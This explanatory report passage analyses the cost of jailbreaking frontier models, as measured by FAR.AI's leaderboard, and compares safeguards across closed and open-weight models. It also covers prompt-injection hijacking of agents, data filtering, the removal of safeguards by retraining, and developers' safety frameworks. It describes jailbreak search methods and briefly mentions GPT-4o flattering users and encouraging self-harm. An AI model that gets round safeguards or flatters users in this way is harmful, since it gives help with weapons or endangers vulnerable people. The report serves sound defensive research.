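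The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains, and tested 1,500 combinations of 67 common jailbreak techniques. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened them in three rounds. A combination had to work on half of 8 requests from a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of all 72.

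Automated graders judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of a list of harmful details. FAR.AI's own testers checked 600 answers by hand and agreed with the graders on 89%. The graders missed nearly a quarter of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the reported number of successes is more likely to be too low than too high.

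The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI's headline price is an average. It divides the cost of the random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

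However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten successes may be ten versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also describe a thrifty attacker who takes combinations in random order and tries each one on 8 requests. If fewer than half succeed, the attacker drops it. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests each and stops at the first that reaches 75%. The expected cost is roughly

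price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an attempt costs one cent, one combination in ten passes the quick test and one in fifty is universal. Each combination needs 8 attempts, and the one in ten that passes needs another 95, for an average of 17.5. Testing fifty combinations therefore costs $8.75. If the successes are similar enough to represent only half as many distinct ideas, correcting for this doubles the cost to $17.50.

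When a search finds nothing, this formula gives an infinite price, so FAR.AI reports a lower limit instead. If none of 1,000 combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, and putting that rate into the formula gives $14,200. FAR.AI reports the same limit for every system in which it found no universal jailbreak, so the figure reflects the size of the search and can't be used to rank those systems' defences.

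The table gives the thrifty attacker's cost in each domain. After it comes the share of harmful requests that the API blocked before the model began to answer, when FAR.AI sent them without any jailbreak. (The shares are averages over FAR.AI's two equal sets of requests.)

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102; 39% blocked | $307; 1% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 1% |
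| Biological | over $14,200; 82% | over $14,200; 99% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136; 6% | $393; 0% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 11% |
| Explosives | $164; 0% | $316; 0% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 8% |
| Cyber | $206; 0% | $581; 0% | over $14,200; 100% | over $14,200; 88% |

The four models differ much less when no jailbreak is used. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times this way. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. A buyer who tried a few dangerous questions would probably conclude that all four were well protected.

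FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. One of those figures is an average and the other is a lower limit for the thrifty attacker. If only the thrifty attacker's costs are compared, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are at least 70 to 140 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skips the quick test and checks every combination in full would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and up to $6,200 for Gemini. The models rank in the same order in all of these comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the attacker works.

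FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker has its software, so the prices are better for comparing systems than for predicting what a criminal would pay. It left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, including the automated technique from UK AISI, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Those attacks are most useful against the most robust systems, so the leaderboard may make Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look more robust than they are. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that the organisation deliberately did not set the hardest possible test. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

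FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds reliably yields practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use and describe publicly, such as separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it replies. Attackers can break a system that fails the standard in ways that competitors have already learned to prevent, but a system that passes may still be insecure. The launch post suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

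### Comparisons that include open-weight models

The July leaderboard covers no open-weight models, but FAR.AI tested one separately in May. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. These success rates don't translate into a dollar price, but finding a jailbreak costs almost nothing when a free one already works.

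CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares safeguards more broadly, across three Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) and four American closed-weight ones (three versions of Claude Opus, and GPT-5.5). GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones.

The cyber results depended on how the tester presented the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused, in up to 300 steps, during 10 tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when the request doesn't sound malicious.

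GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used automated attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed-weight ones.

CAISI compared deployment contexts as much as models. It reached the American models through cloud APIs with their developers' classifiers switched on, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added safeguards. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API, or any independent host, and it warns that results there might differ. It also left the models' trained refusals in place. Someone running a private copy could remove them, so the results understate how easy misuse can be. Because every American model was closed and every Chinese model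 was open, there is no way to separate the effect of openness from differences between the two countries' developers in these results.

CAISI reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The newest assessment of a Kimi model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or to attack a simulated network.

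Gray Swan (2026) launched a more recent tracker, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Nvidia helped to develop. Gray Swan tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. One benchmark covers prompt injection, the broader term for attacks that use hidden instructions. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia is an American company, so weak results are not limited to Chinese developers.

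Google did well on prompt injection, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in four of FAR.AI's five domains. Prompt injection mostly harms the paying customer whose agent the attacker takes over, so the economic models would predict that developers work harder on stopping it than on refusing help with weapons. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two tests used different generations of Gemini.

### Whether robustness reflects investment

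UK AISI writes that differences in how hard systems are to misuse usually come from the resources a company has put into building, testing and deploying defences, and from its decisions about which systems get the most advanced ones. In its launch post, FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to "more than a year of steady investment", though neither organisation measured spending.

UK AISI has a better view than most outsiders because its testers have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses. That cooperation also makes it harder to infer how much the companies themselves invested in safety from how robust their systems are, since the institute did some of the work with British taxpayers' money.

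Another possible explanation for the differences between types of request is that, as the institute points out, developers may find it easier to block categories with few legitimate uses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but security professionals regularly need the same help that criminals want. A developer could therefore spend equally on both areas and get better protection in biology. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since all four APIs blocked most biological requests and the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model.

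But it can't explain why companies differ within the same category. The Google and SpaceXAI APIs blocked none of the plain cyber requests before the model answered, while OpenAI's blocked 88% and Anthropic's blocked all of them. Company effort is a much more plausible explanation, because such filters cost money to build and run.

FAR.AI's expert found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found a similar or larger number for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI may have considered biology the most important risk or the easiest to fix, and these two explanations are hard to separate within one company.

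Filters are also only part of the protection. OpenAI's API blocked only 1% of the plain chemical requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in that domain. Refusal training or later screening must have provided most of the protection, so judging OpenAI's investment by its visible filters would underestimate it.

Experience with attacks may matter as much as money. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defence that July. Both companies therefore had about a year to learn from attacks before FAR.AI tested them. A company that started later might spend as much and still lag, although it could also save money by copying published methods.

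A robustness score can also make crude protection look good. FAR.AI scored only harmful requests, so a service that refused every chemistry question would have scored perfectly in that domain. Anthropic's API blocked every harmful request in all five domains, but the leaderboard has no matching figure for harmless ones, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's classifiers are precise or merely strict. Strict classifiers are cheaper to build, even if they lose the company some legitimate business.

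Comparing investment is even harder for open-weight developers. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, while Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in half a year. Z.ai could devote a larger share of its budget to safeguards than Anthropic and still release a less robust model. CAISI's test of a self-hosted copy also reflects only work that went into the weights, so it would miss anything Z.ai spent on filters for its own API.

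### Whether protecting only the leading systems helps

In its launch post, FAR.AI argues that the security of all frontier AI depends greatly on the weakest model that attackers can reach. If Claude refuses to help, an attacker will probably try other models. Each refusal has some value because the search takes time and the attacker may give up or attract attention, but that value is small when the next model costs $58 to break.

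FAR.AI's researchers also found that closed-weight models often refused to rate the harmful requests drafted for the test, so they used three open-weight models instead. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the first drafts.

This weakens the incentive to invest in safeguards. A developer bears the whole cost of a strong safeguard, but the safeguard protects the public much less if a rival's equally capable model will give the same help. The developer's reputation may still benefit if its own model wasn't the one that helped.

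The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools and less protected models. The scale thus measures marginal risk, so as unprotected models improve, the same flaw in a leading system will score lower even if its developer has done nothing to fix it. The forum says companies should still deal with flaws that score zero through their normal procedures, but a low score gives them less reason to fix them quickly.

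UK AISI accepts that nobody can safeguard every model that reaches a given level of ability, because building such models keeps getting cheaper. It still argues for strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems, because these can provide time to adapt. The institute calls this time an adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability first appears in protected systems and when it becomes cheaply available without protection. During this period, defenders can put the same capability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare.

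How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed-weight models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It judged the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on cyber tasks, and with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, overall. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind, at about eight months overall, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Estimates of the general gap also vary with the test. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated it at 4 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks,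 and at most 8 months on METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete.

Even a short lag can cover important abilities. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed-weight models had managed six and seven. In 41 exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it liked on the target, which the leading models achieved in 20 tasks on average. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what they could do, so these figures show what the safeguards normally hold back. (The simulated network had no active defenders, and a real one would be harder to attack.)

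But the buffer lasts as long as the open-weight lag only if every leading closed-weight model is well protected. If one isn't, the buffer ends as soon as that model acquires the capability. FAR.AI found cheap jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in every domain except biology. In those domains, the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI delay misuse only until Google or SpaceXAI catches up, which could well take less than 4 months. Better protection for Gemini and Grok would lengthen the buffer, but only up to the length of the open-weight lag. Beyond that point, further work on closed-weight systems would still make misuse less convenient but would delay it little.

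How much a few months help depends on what defenders have to do. A software company can often fix a known flaw within weeks, though its customers may take much longer to install the update. Developing a vaccine or setting up better screening of DNA orders can take years. UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months applies only to cyber tasks, so the buffer in biology could be shorter or longer.

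## Experiments on safeguards built into downloadable models

When an open-weight model matches the capabilities of a protected one, the only safeguards certain to come with it are those built into its weights. Its developer therefore has to do most of its useful safety spending before releasing the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open weights with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed-weight model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

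After a model is released, spending on screening, monitoring, bans and patches protects only the developer's own service, because the developer can't impose them on other people's copies. Every copy can still benefit from spending on filtering training data, making safeguards hard to remove or testing the model before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set the capability levels that trigger precautions more conservatively, because no later control will reduce the risk.

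Refusal training is a poor investment by this standard, since people with modest skills and little money can remove it. Many open-weight developers do not seem to have invested much in it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten major developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Developers may see little point in perfecting refusals that are so easy to remove, but refusals still stop careless and unskilled users.

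### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured it in ten open-weight models: five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

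The team, from FAR.AI, knew of no benchmark that directly measures how well a model answers realistic, high-risk questions, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. It multiplied two substitutes instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Most of the questions are harmless, but the knowledge they cover would also be useful to someone planning an attack. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A model with 80% accuracy and 5% compliance would score 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05). If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 95%, it would score 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95), and the safety gap would be 0.72.

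Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, and accuracy hardly changed. Refusal training had taught the models to decline these requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

The gap grew with model size. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, so a larger model could answer more of them correctly once it stopped refusing. With safeguards on, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 at every size. A developer that tested only the protected version would see almost no change from one generation to the next, even though the danger from a copy without safeguards was growing. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

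The scores are rough. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. The smallest Llama model's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge of biology, in which case knowledge grows more steeply with model size than the scores do. But a model that can answer a harmless exam question may still give poor advice about a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

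### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of text, except that for some models they left out documents about the kinds of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter worked in two steps. A program first kept every document that contained fewer than two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", which was more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

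The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour (a price taken from a later study). This estimate excludes staff time and the expert labels needed to train the classifier. A company training a much larger model on much more text would pay more for filtering, but probably still a small fraction of its training bill.

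The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the biology test that hid the alternative answers. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, it had deliberately erred toward filtering too much, and it warns that discarding so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The team then trained the models on biology documents of the kind it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (weight updates), covering about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed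 after several hundred steps or fewer.

The team wrote 1,000 biology questions to test what happens when a user supplies the missing material, and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences held when the team both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model, although a novice might still benefit from having the model explain it.

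A closed-weight developer could use this weakness to its advantage by giving everybody the filtered model and giving only trusted customers access to a library of the missing material. An open-weight developer cannot reserve the library for some users.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a technical task, but can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without them. In their own experiment, they tested only small, text-only models not trained as chatbots, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

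### Filtering protein models

Like downloadable chatbots, protein language models could help someone misuse biology. They learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and researchers use them to predict how a protein will behave. They are usually open-weight and much smaller than the leading chatbots. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found safeguards on 95% of the frontier language models in its data on notable biological AI, but on only 1.4% of the other biological models.

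Some developers of biological models filter their training data. To test how well this works, the UK AI Security Institute and academic partners trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

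The filter made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It had more effect on larger models. On the task of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the improvement from the smallest model to the largest was only 36% as large with the filter as without it for viral proteins, but 99% as large for other proteins. The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

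The protection was also uneven across virus families. Most of the model's lost performance on viruses came from retroviruses, and its performance on some other families barely fell. A developer could therefore report a good average even if the filter did little to reduce performance on the viruses that worried the developer most.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. By a common rule of thumb, that is less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the model originally. The cost increased with model size, so the safeguard might be harder to undo in larger models, but the experiment tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

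Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that reversing its protection would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues stress that their models resisted over ten times as much retraining as earlier ones, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that even this much retraining is cheap. Both are right, but the dollar figure matters more to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

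However, O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data could be a bigger obstacle than the price of computing, because creating WMDP and its documents cost more than $200,000, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect than those fairly harmless substitutes. This is less reassuring for protein models, since researchers share protein sequences in public databases.

Lack of skill also stops some people from retraining a model, but this may be changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models.

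### The state of tamper resistance

Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer working on tamper resistance can therefore only try to make removing a safeguard take too much effort for the people it is worried about. Even that may not last, because one capable person can remove the safeguard and pass the modified model on to others.

Data filtering is the most durable safeguard so far, but how well it works depends on how the developer does it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss. OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed-weight model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut.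 One likely reason is that a model can still learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such documents.

A developer may discover such a failure only after a long and expensive training run, and might have to start again to correct it. Casper and colleagues list other unsolved problems, such as filtering text in many languages and removing knowledge of how to attack computers without also removing knowledge of how to defend them. They also find developers' efforts hard to compare, because model documentation often omits how much data a developer removed and how much computing the filtering used.

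Another approach could give developers a commercial reason to invest in safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues describe experiments that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part. From one training run, the developer could then sell the complete model to vetted customers and publish the reduced one. That would avoid some of the revenue lost through filtering, but the published model would still have to withstand retraining.

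### Testing the worst case before release

Because safeguards can fail after release, a developer also needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI tried to estimate this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

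In biology, the modified model scored below OpenAI's closed-weight o3 on every internal test except one of practical know-how that scientists often don't write down, where it scored a point higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a slightly different result for the same subject, with gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model. In outside tests by SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

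The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than a lack of specialist knowledge.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to its decision to publish.

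The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training or tools. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker could try to restore the biology material OpenAI had filtered out.

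OpenAI has not said what the exercise cost. It required specialist staff, expert-written data, outside testers and a training system that few companies have, so a small developer would struggle to repeat it. OpenAI also had more to lose from a scandal than most developers, and publishing a reassuring result helped its reputation.

A developer repeating the exercise today could not assume the same result. In 2025, every model in OpenAI's comparison failed the simulated network attacks. By 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed one, though on a different network. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in AI cyber capability, from two closed-weight models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, so similar abilities could soon be available to download.

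Wallace and colleagues anticipated this. They wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then require both new ways to stop users from retraining them for harm and more investment in society's defences.

### How much testing a release needs

OpenAI's decision relied partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools. By this reasoning, a developer whose model is well below the frontier can spend less on testing and safeguards. Someone planning an attack could already download a better model, so protecting the weaker one would prevent little harm. Heavy testing requirements would mostly burden small companies and universities, and might discourage releases that help researchers and businesses. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only models that approach the frontier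 in some risky area, partly to avoid burdening other developers.

A model that is below the frontier in general may still be ahead in a particular field. A protein model with 3 billion parameters can't hold a conversation, but may be better than any chatbot at predicting the effects of a mutation. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models need a lot of computing and expertise to run and modify, which restricts misuse to well-resourced attackers. Many more people could misuse a somewhat weaker model that runs on ordinary hardware.

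The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 5% and every developer compares its model only with the previous one. After ten releases the risk would be 63% higher, even though every model had passed its developer's test. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

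Judging models by marginal risk can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability has the strongest reason to test carefully or hold the model back. If it publishes anyway, the next developer can argue that its own release adds no risk. An absolute limit on risk would remove that excuse, but it could also stop a developer from publishing a model that adds very little. Using both measures seems sensible. Marginal risk can help identify models that need less scrutiny, and an absolute limit can set the point at which comparisons with rivals no longer count.

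Marginal risk is also difficult to measure. A developer has to know what an attacker could do with existing models, and even OpenAI tested its rivals' models only as released. Testing every competing model properly could easily cost more than testing the developer's own.

Evaluators can control the cost of testing by starting with cheap tests and moving on to expensive ones only when necessary. Under the approach in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an evaluation must first be informative enough to be useful, and no less burdensome test should provide the same information. The evaluator then weighs any further information against the extra burden. If a model does badly on a basic biology quiz, the developer might reasonably stop there. If it gets nearly everything right, the quiz can no longer show how capable it is, and the developer needs a harder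 test, perhaps with longer tasks and access to tools. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. According to the paper, there is no good method yet for weighing information against burden.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) apply proportional evaluation to open-weight models, arguing that evaluators designed most existing practices for closed ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, labeled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Some of those models may have needed little testing, and some developers may have run unpublished tests. But proportional evaluation is supposed to be affordable for developers of modest models, so cost alone doesn't explain why most families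 met none of the criteria.

Public bodies could take on some of the safety work. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that AI safety institutes develop common risk thresholds and testing methods, and that developers publish a model's weights only when they can show that doing so is safe enough. Shared tests would save each developer the expense of designing its own and make results easier to compare across countries. The developer would still have to pay for filtering the training data, because this has to happen before the model is trained.

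## What developers' documents show about where effort goes

Developers describe their safeguards in two main kinds of document. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities would lead the company to add protection. A system card comes with a particular model and reports how the company tested it and which safeguards it chose. Both contain little information about costs, though a few announcements and technical papers give them.

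### What the frameworks cover

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four abilities that call for extra precautions. Two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons and replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two are sabotaging an organisation that relies on the AI system and automating research in fields such as AI. Once a model can help with known weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses) and continual checks for new jailbreaks.

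Cyberattacks are not among the four, but Anthropic's newest models have extensive safeguards against them. These safeguards are among the company's largest protections, so its framework alone does not show everywhere its effort goes.

Anthropic's policy covers internal use. The Risk Report it publishes every three to six months must include any internal model that runs large-scale research without human involvement. Its separate safety roadmap also aims to prevent dangerous use "within Anthropic itself". In its recommendations to the whole industry, the company acknowledges that internal tools can be "less restricted than product surfaces" (the services customers use).

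The policy's main text addresses cloud resale only by requiring a senior officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. Anthropic added a more specific rule when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, announcing that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies. Stored records make it easier to detect attacks spread over many requests, so the rule extends part of Anthropic's monitoring to customers who use its models through cloud companies.

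The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared nine developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though some of the frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model.

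The table compares the frameworks by deployment context. The entries for most companies come from the index's summary, so a dash means the summary mentions no specific commitment, though the company may still have one.

| Developer | Risks that lead to safeguards or testing | Cloud resale and customised models | Internal use | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research; in practice also cyberattacks | Keeps traffic from other companies' services for 30 days; no specific rule on customised models | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Policy covers theft of weights |
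| OpenAI | Biology and cybersecurity, among others | — | Institute urges it to assess risks before broad internal use | Tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before release |
| Google DeepMind | Latest update added manipulation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | — | Latest update added it | — |
| Meta | Loss of control over AI; bug bounties cover catastrophic risks | — | — | Acknowledges that monitoring after release is underdeveloped |
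| xAI | Has thresholds, with no link to release decisions | — | — | — |
| Mistral | No full framework | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek | No framework | — | — | — |
| Z.ai | No framework by June 2026; later co-wrote guidance | Guidance asks hosts and deployers for checks | Some measures against internal threats | Guidance sorts releases into three risk zones |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the nine companies | — | — | — |

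The column on cloud resale and customised models is the emptiest. The developer shares control with another company here, and the economic models predict that each will leave some of the safety work to the other. The frameworks are consistent with that prediction, but contracts between the companies may contain terms that the frameworks omit.

### One model with two levels of safeguard

A company may also deliberately protect the same model differently for different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

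Anthropic lifts the safeguards separately for each field. When it launched the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Cyber defenders would get a version without the cyber safeguards but with the biology and chemistry ones still on.

Claude Security gives customers a third kind of access. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining a trusted access programme. Anthropic instead restricts the task, so these customers benefit from the stronger model's skill at finding flaws but cannot ask it for anything else.

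The case for trusted users is that attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so knowing who is asking can help a company tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a program that exploits a particular software flaw, and ten of them are criminals. If the company uses a classifier that sees only the text of the requests, it must either turn away 990 honest people or help ten criminals. If it can vet 400 of the honest users and mistakenly admits one criminal, it can help those 400 and still stop nine of the ten criminals.

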